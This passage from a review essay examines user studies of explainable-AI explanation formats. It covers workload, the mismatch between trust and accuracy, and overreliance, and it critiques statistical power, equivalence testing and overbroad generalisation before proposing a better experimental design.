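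Changing the format of information has affected reported workload more clearly in settings other than model explanation. In *A Spatial Knowledge Acquisition Comparison Between Digital Visual Thematic Maps* (2026), 20 blind participants reported a NASA-TLX score of 27.4 when they explored map data in a table and 34.1 with an interactive text map. With the text map, they had to build a picture of the area from a sequence of sounds, while the table had a familiar layout.

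Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts in a study of 134 industrial decision-makers. Overall, the chatbot lowered total workload on the raw NASA-TLX, but its advantage shrank as tasks required people to combine more pieces of information. This is consistent with cognitive fit theory, since a dashboard keeps everything in view while a chatbot gives one answer at a time. The chatbot also did some of the searching for people, so format alone may not explain the difference in workload.

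The amount of information does not reliably predict reported workload either. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested a tool that added 116 highlighted phrases to a research paper and an average of seven linked points per figure. People who used the tool gave NASA-TLX ratings that did not differ significantly from those of people who read the plain paper. But further tests could not establish that the workloads were the same, and only eight people rated the version with the additions.

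The evidence on machine-learning explanations is limited, but it suggests that people take longer to study more graphs and that information that does part of the task can greatly reduce the effort they report. None of these experiments shows that format alone changes that effort. A better test would present the same facts as a chart or as text, each in a short and a long version, and time the reading separately from the task.

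## Do confidence and trust match how well people do?

Confidence and trust often don't match performance. In several experiments, explanations made people more confident or more trusting of the system without making them more accurate, or while making them worse at catching its mistakes. In other experiments, the explanation with the best ratings also led to the most correct answers. The match depends largely on the participants' task and on whether the system is ever wrong.

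### How much fat is on the plate?

An early study, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), used a simulated AI that classified photos of meals by whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. An "inductive" explanation showed photos of four meals that the AI had classed as similar. A "deductive" explanation listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and the explanation could reveal the mistake, for example by listing avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

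The researchers tested these explanations in two online experiments. In one, 183 people saw a meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a forward simulation task, which the researchers call a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and used both kinds of explanation, and another 37 had either the recommendation without an explanation or no AI.

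| | Predicting the AI: photos | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: photos | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decision preferred the photos, while people who had to make the decision themselves preferred the ingredients, even though the ingredients left them worse at catching mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

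The researchers think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so those in the prediction experiment favoured the photos, which they rated as less demanding. Someone making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and a list of ingredients may look convincing enough to encourage this. In a small follow-up that supports this idea, 11 people did the real decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photos, probably because talking made them study the explanations more closely.

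The experiments show that people's success at forward simulation (predicting a model's output) is a poor guide to which explanations they will like or use well when they have a decision to make. They don't show that pictures are better than words, because the photos and the list contained different information. The finding about forward simulation also limits what we can conclude from the study of rules and weights by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, whose participants predicted and changed a model's output but never used it to make a decision of their own.

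### What an explanation leaves out

People can also read an explanation correctly and then assume it tells them more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models in the study predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four types of explanation:

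- a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change as two features varied
- a counterfactual, written as a sentence
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with a table of weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information in the explanation. The other was about information the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For one bar chart, for example, the first statement was that insulin had no effect on the model's predictions, which was true because insulin was not one of the three features the model used. The second was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk. Participants couldn't infer this from the chart, because the bars showed how much the model relied on BMI and age but not whether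 they raised or lowered the risk.

| Explanation | Right about stated information | Right about left-out information |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. Guessing among three answers would score 33%, so with most of the explanations, people did worse than guessing on the left-out information.

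Average confidence fell only slightly, from 72 for stated information to 67 for left-out information on a scale from 0 to 100, while accuracy fell from 64% to about 28%. For stated information, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not, whichever explanation they saw. For left-out information, people who read something into the explanation that wasn't there were more confident than those who did not. This reversal was significant for the bar chart and for the model itself. Questions about stated information alone would have made confidence look like a useful guide to accuracy.

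Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-interpret most. This pattern may partly reflect how people answer when they are confused. Someone baffled by an explanation may choose "cannot infer" both for information it states, where that answer is wrong, and for information it leaves out, where it is right. Less confident participants chose this answer only slightly more often than average, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out for a particular explanation. Either way, people do over-interpret explanations, and their mistake resembles that of the 91% who thought they could use a SHAP chart to work out how a house's price would change.

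### Decide, see the advice, decide again

Unlike ratings, the two-step test, in which people decide both before and after seeing the advice, can show whether they follow advice at the right times. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a version of this test.

Researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. Suppose a person expects a struggling student to graduate, the AI agrees, and both are wrong. An older definition counts this as overreliance because the person's final answer matches bad advice. A newer definition counts only cases where the person starts with the right answer and then switches to the AI's wrong one. In the review, ten studies used the older definition, ten used the newer one, and two used another approach.

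Spillner and colleagues used the two-step test with 283 people who predicted whether students would drop out. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw which features had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text. All three formats gave the same information.

People took about four seconds over their final decision without an explanation, 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their initial choice as when it disagreed, so they seem to study an explanation mainly when it contradicts their choice.

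When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the chart by 4.9, while highlighting had no significant effect. Someone with a 36% chance of switching without an explanation would have a 79% chance with the text and a 73% chance with the chart. Both estimates are very uncertain (the plausible range for the text is 2 to 22 times the odds), so they don't show that text is more persuasive than a chart.

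Being persuasive is also different from being helpful. A good explanation would make people switch often when the AI is right and seldom when it is wrong:

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

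People new to AI found the text almost as convincing when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience who saw the chart gave in to wrong advice slightly more often than to right advice. The researchers describe these subgroup differences without testing them, so the differences are weak evidence for choosing a format.

Comparing the chart and text with the other two conditions is also risky. The researchers scripted the AI's suggestions in the earlier round, but used a real model in the later round, when they collected the chart and text data. Some of the extra switching could come from the change of AI.

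Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, about the same as the AI's accuracy alone. People were right 75% of the time when they made the final decision in under two seconds and 67% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because they spent longer on hard cases.

Showing people an AI's answer before its explanation separates the effects of the two. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students answer visual puzzles alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing its explanation, which was either a text or a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%, while confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed little (3.66 to 3.61). Confidence rose to 3.81 after students saw the explanation, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

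### Reasons for changing a shift plan

Experienced professionals can also like explanations that don't change their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. The participants were 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. Each judged six suggestions with a brief reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

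| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of looking time on the advice | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of looking time on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |

Only the shares of looking time changed significantly; scores on the trust questionnaire did not. In the interviews, however, participants made 32 positive comments about explanations and four negative ones, and five people said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. The same people's questionnaire answers and interview comments therefore did not match.

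Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reassured people, who then checked the plan less than they otherwise would have. But the reasons also added text to the advice area, which would raise its share of looking time even if people checked the plan as carefully as before. Average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute times. They also didn't score the suggestions as good or bad, so we can't tell whether less checking would have done any harm.

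In the study, participants who rated themselves more confident in their own decisions accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions, so higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean higher trust.

Lower confidence can also be appropriate. In another part of the study, participants read forecasts of staffing needs. Adding a shaded band to show the uncertainty cut their confidence from 5.00 to 3.94, while their scores on the questions common to both versions hardly changed. Some loss of confidence is reasonable because a forecast for the coming month is uncertain. But many participants misread the band, looking for its highest point instead of its width, so they may have lost confidence partly because the display confused them.

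### Why the system has to be wrong sometimes

Higher trust helps only if the advice is good. A format that persuades people to accept every suggestion will raise their accuracy if the system is nearly always right, and lower it if they would have done better alone. If the system never errs during a test, researchers can't tell whether participants understood or were only persuaded, because agreeing with everything gets a perfect score.

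In the food experiment, when the AI was right, people scored 81% with the ingredients and 78% with the photos, a difference that could be due to chance. When it was wrong, they scored 48% with the ingredients and 63% with the photos. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so the overall scores were almost equal, at about 73% and 74%. If the AI had always been right, the ingredients would have looked at least as good as the photos, and people's greater trust in them would have seemed justified.

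By these figures, the ingredients work better if the AI is wrong less than one time in six, and the photos work better if it is wrong more often. This is only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a more accurate AI. But it shows why researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately, so that designers can weigh them by how often the real system fails and how serious its failures are.

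Cohen and colleagues built such a test by choosing ten puzzles, four of which the AI had got wrong. With a text explanation, students followed 84% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. With a list showing the probability of each option, they followed 76% and corrected 38%. These differences were not quite significant with 20 students per group, but the text explanation would have looked better than the list if the test had included only puzzles the AI got right.

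Several of the format comparisons lack this safeguard. The advice was always right in both the egg study and the study of online claims, so neither could detect overreliance.

People also need some way to notice the AI's mistakes. In one of the food tasks, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could catch this by comparing the photos. If neither the explanation nor a person's own knowledge reveals an error, we can learn little about the format from that person's failure to catch it.

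### What ratings are good for

Buçinca and colleagues argue that ratings of trust and preference should complement measures of performance, since they may predict whether people will pay attention to a system at all.

Ratings sometimes track performance, too. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI was again wrong on four out of ten. Each group of 20 saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one kind of support:

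| Support | Right answers | Wrong AI answers corrected | Understanding (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% | not rated | not rated |
| Text by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Text by an expert | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 4.00 |

Students rated the language model's text highest and did best with it. The three kinds of support ranked in the same order on students' ratings of understanding as on their scores. Trust matched the scores less closely, because students trusted the probabilities slightly more than the expert's text but got fewer answers right with them. They gave the language model's text a trust rating of 4.45 but left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

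Other studies also suggest that people can tell when an explanation is hard to read. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, explanations ranked the same on rated ease of understanding as on scores for stated information, with the map of two features highest and the model itself lowest. People who saw SHAP's force plot rated it less informative than a bar chart and did worse with it on basic questions. But ease of reading is only part of understanding. The map and the bar chart were rated easiest but had the lowest scores for left-out information. Most members of the public who said they understood an explanation of a cancer risk could not pick the correct meaning of its percentages.

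Asking people about their experience can also explain a result that their decisions leave unclear. Three of the 16 hospital staff had not noticed the reasons under the AI's suggestions. For them, the unchanged acceptance rate reflects where the designers put the text, not the quality of the reasons.

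## How much does a finding of no difference prove?

A null result is good evidence of no difference only if the study was large enough to detect one. Chakraborty and colleagues found no significant difference between their three formats and concluded in their paper's title that explanation format does not matter, but their experiment would probably have missed a difference of ten percentage points between formats.

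### What a p-value of .47 means

The test of success rates across the three formats gave a p-value of .47. If format had no effect, chance would produce differences at least as large as the observed ones 47% of the time, so the data give no reason to think the formats differ. The p-value does not mean there is a 47% chance that the formats are the same, and a small study will often produce a p-value this high even when a difference exists.

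A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives a range of true differences that fit the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For two groups of equal size, the interval extends this far on either side of the observed difference:

Margin = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group)

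In the egg study, success rates with explanations had a standard deviation of .32, and 71 people saw each format. The margin is 1.96 × .32 × √(2 ÷ 71) = .105, or about 10 points. Even if the chart and text groups had identical success rates, the true difference could still be as large as about 10 points in either direction. For comparison, success rose by 25 points when explanations appeared.

The same calculation can be done for the number of trials people needed, since the averages for each format are public. People with text needed 0.25 more trials on average than people with rules, plus or minus about 0.37. Text could therefore be slightly better than rules, or worse by up to about 0.6 trials, which is three-quarters of the drop in trials that came with explanations.

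These figures are approximate because each person cooked only three eggs with an explanation, so their success rate could take only four values, and because the researchers used a rank-based test. The standard deviation may also be nearer .35, since the published averages seem to leave out people who never succeeded. That would widen the 10-point margin to about 11.

### What the egg study could detect

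Statistical power depends on the same quantities. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a study needs roughly this many people:

People per group = 2 × (2.80 × standard deviation ÷ true difference)²

The 2.80 is the 1.96 from the margin plus 0.84, which provides the 80% chance.

| True difference between two formats | Chance of detecting it with 71 people per format | People per format needed for an 80% chance |
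|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | 640 |
| 10 points | 46% | 160 |
| 15 points | 80% | 71 |
| 20 points | 96% | 40 |

Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that they needed 62 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of 0.2, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. But comparing two formats at that level takes about 390 people per group. With 71 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.47 and only a 22% chance of detecting 0.2. The calculation may have been for a different comparison. Testing the same people with and without explanations takes about 200 people in total for an effect of 0.2, which is close to the planned total of 186.

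### How to show that two formats are about equal

Researchers who want to claim that formats are equally good can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then run one test to rule out that text is better than the chart by at least that much, and another to rule out that it is worse by at least that much. If both succeed, the formats are equivalent within the margin. In practice, researchers check whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin.

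With a margin of 10 points, the egg study had little chance of passing an equivalence test. Its 90% interval would extend 8.8 points on either side of the observed difference, so two formats could differ by at most 1.2 points in the results. If the formats were truly identical, that would happen about one time in six. The study would have needed about 175 people per format for an 80% chance of passing.

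Ten points is also a generous margin, since it is two-fifths of the rise that came with explanations. A company whose engineers tune machines every day might care about a difference of five points, and a study with that margin would need about 700 people per format. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, they can pick one that fits their result.

### The opposite mistake

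Readers could make the reverse error with the egg study's trust questionnaire, as with its frustration scores, and conclude that the formats differed. Rules significantly raised five of the six trust subscales, the chart raised three and text raised one. But when the researchers compared the formats directly, they found no significant difference in total trust (p = .26) or in any subscale.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose trust rises by 0.20 points with rules and 0.10 with text, each with a margin of error of 0.15. The rise with rules is significant because its interval (0.05 to 0.35) excludes zero, while the rise with text is not significant because its interval (−0.05 to 0.25) includes zero. But the difference between the two rises is 0.10, with a margin of error of 0.21, so it could easily be zero.

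At least one of the significant changes was also tiny. Five of the six subscale averages in the rules group changed significantly, but two of the six show no change in the published table, which rounds to one decimal place.

### How sensitive were the other studies?

The next table shows the same calculation for other comparisons in which each person saw only one format. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

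| Comparison | People per format | d with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, any two formats | 71 | 0.47 |
| Delaunay, graphics and text in one task | 60 | 0.51 |
| Robbemond and colleagues, chart and text | 57 and 62 | 0.51 |
| Nyberg and colleagues, text and colour | About 31 | 0.71 |
| Fernandes and Sardinha, text and audio | 14 and 10 | 1.2 |

None of these studies could reliably detect a small difference.

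Collaris and colleagues calculated that they needed about 288 people for a 90% chance of detecting a d of 0.5, after allowing for three comparisons between SHAP charts, and analysed 267. They later write that their large sample let them test for "potentially small differences", but their sample-size calculation does not support this. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a d of 0.2 would have taken about six times as many people, or 1,800. Asking each person several questions about two charts, and then running a second experiment, gave them some extra precision, but probably not enough to detect a d of 0.2. They say they tested so few charts because each new one would have required about 100 more people.

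In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust*, a version of the cancer-risk paper, Rago, Vivek and colleagues (2024) state that they could detect effects as small as d = 0.31 in the public and 0.38 in medical students. These figures apply only to comparisons of SHAP with occlusion, in which each person rated both. The comparison of the occlusion chart with the occlusion text, the only one that tests format alone, was between different people and much less precise. On a 0–10 scale, the public rated their understanding of the text 1.06 points higher than that of the chart (interval 0.19 to 1.94), while the students rated it 0.09 points lower (interval −0.97 to 0.79).

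The public and medical students could have the same true preference, even though text appears to help only the public. The gap between the two results is 1.15 points, with a margin of error of about 1.24.

Within-subjects studies can detect smaller effects. With 128 participants, a preregistered experiment by Truss and colleagues on adding text to charts had an 80% chance of detecting an average change about 0.25 times the standard deviation of individual participants' changes.

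### Many outcomes from the same people

If a study tests 19 independent outcomes at the 5% threshold and format affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The chance is lower when outcomes are correlated, as effort and frustration are. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a result needs a p-value below .0026 to be significant.

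Chakraborty and colleagues report no such correction for their main tests. This further weakens their claim that formats have distinct advantages, but it doesn't weaken their finding of no difference between formats, because a correction would only have made differences harder to find.

Correcting for many tests also reduces power. With the stricter threshold, the egg study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was at least 0.65, instead of 0.47. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids most of this loss. Even together, the 19 null results are not strong evidence of equality, because they all come from the same 213 people and every test could miss the same modest effect.

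### Who took part, and in what?

A precise result can still apply only to the people and the task in the study. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of these, 88% gave no reason for their sample size, and 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general. Of the 152 papers that presented their participants as lay users, 70% showed no sign of checking for a technical background.

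They also found no significant evidence that papers with broad conclusions had larger samples (p = .061). This null result is fragile, because when they left out papers without peer review, the p-value fell to .027 and the broad papers did have significantly larger samples.

Peters and Carman recommend the past tense for results, because "participants preferred" is a narrower claim than "people prefer". By their standard, "explanation format does not matter" is too broad a title for the egg study. The researchers accepted only people with advanced English, 63% of participants had a university degree, and about half used AI frequently or very frequently. People like this may read a chart, a list and a sentence about equally well, while people with weaker English might struggle with the sentence.

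Screening can hide differences in the same way. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who could not show that they understood the explanations, and Abdul and colleagues kept only about a fifth of those who tried their survey. If one format is harder to learn, the people who fail to learn it may be left out of the comparison.

With only three eggs, participants had little time to learn a format, but practice can also remove a difference between formats, as it seemed to with force plots. A report of no difference therefore needs to include how much practice participants had.

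Whether a study finds a difference can also depend on its task and setting. In an experiment by Arora and colleagues, described in a survey of 97 papers, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), asking people to manipulate a model's output revealed differences that had not appeared when people were asked to predict it (forward simulation). The survey also describes an experiment by Colley and colleagues in which explanations of a self-driving car raised trust when people saw a simulated drive but not when they saw real-world footage. The gap between an egg cooker and a factory is larger still, so results from one may not hold in the other.

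### Why surveys find mixed results

Rong and colleagues report that about half of the papers comparing explanations with none, or with random ones, found higher trust with explanations. Results for objective understanding were also mixed. In one case, explanations had a significant effect on perceived fairness when the same people saw both conditions, but not when each person saw only one.

Low statistical power alone could produce much of this pattern. If explanations had the same modest effect everywhere and each study had a 50% chance of detecting it, about half the studies would report an effect and half would not, so their results would seem to conflict purely by chance. But low power can't explain everything, because some experiments in the survey found that explanations reduced trust or satisfaction.

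A meta-analysis is better than a count of significant results because it combines the sizes of the effects. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. For performance, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles and estimated a small gain. It also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

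Haag found no significant difference in performance between feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. Haag treats the three types as different ways of presenting information, but they also contain different information, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of format alone. An average across studies could also show no difference even if a type helps on one task and hurts on another.

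Other reviewers blame the way researchers design and report their studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* lists as problems poorly described tasks, studies without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026) reviewed 107 experiments in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* and concluded that researchers still lack a clear account of how explanations affect perceptions and, in turn, real outcomes. They also call for research on long-term effects.

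### An experiment that would separate content from format

The basic requirement is to present every kind of content in every format. In the invented loan example, the applicant earns £30,000 and would have needed £38,000. Four versions could explain the refusal:

| Content | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Bars labelled −15 for income, −8 for debt and +5 for time in the job | "Your income took 15 points off your score, your debt took off 8, and your time in the job added 5." |
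| Threshold | An income scale with labelled marks at £30,000 (you) and £38,000 (needed for a loan) | "You earn £30,000. You would have needed £38,000 to get the loan." |

Each person would see one version. Comparing the columns gives the effect of format, and comparing the rows gives the effect of content. Everyone counts towards both comparisons, so each version needs only half the people that a format would need in a simple two-group study. The design can also show whether text helps more with one kind of content than the other, but detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

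Two more groups would be controls. One would get no explanation at any point, to measure the effect of practice. The other would get a placebic explanation that only repeats the applicant's income, debt and years in the job. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which tested a chess-teaching assistant, argues that almost any explanation raises satisfaction, whatever its quality.

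The researchers should ask as many questions about which feature mattered most as about what income would have been enough, and the bank's system should make some mistakes that participants could notice. They should record reading time separately from answering time, and preregister one main outcome and an equivalence margin. Ideally, they would test loan officers as well as crowd workers.

With a margin of five points and the egg study's standard deviation, the design needs about 350 people per version, or 2,100 across the six groups. At the $3.70 that Chakraborty and colleagues paid each participant, that would cost about $7,800 before platform fees. Giving each person more tasks would reduce the number of people needed, because luck accounts for much of the spread in success rates when each person does only three. With 12 tasks, the standard deviation would probably fall to between .20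 and .25, and 150 to 200 people per version would be enough. Each session would take longer and cost more, but participants would also get four times as much practice with the explanation.
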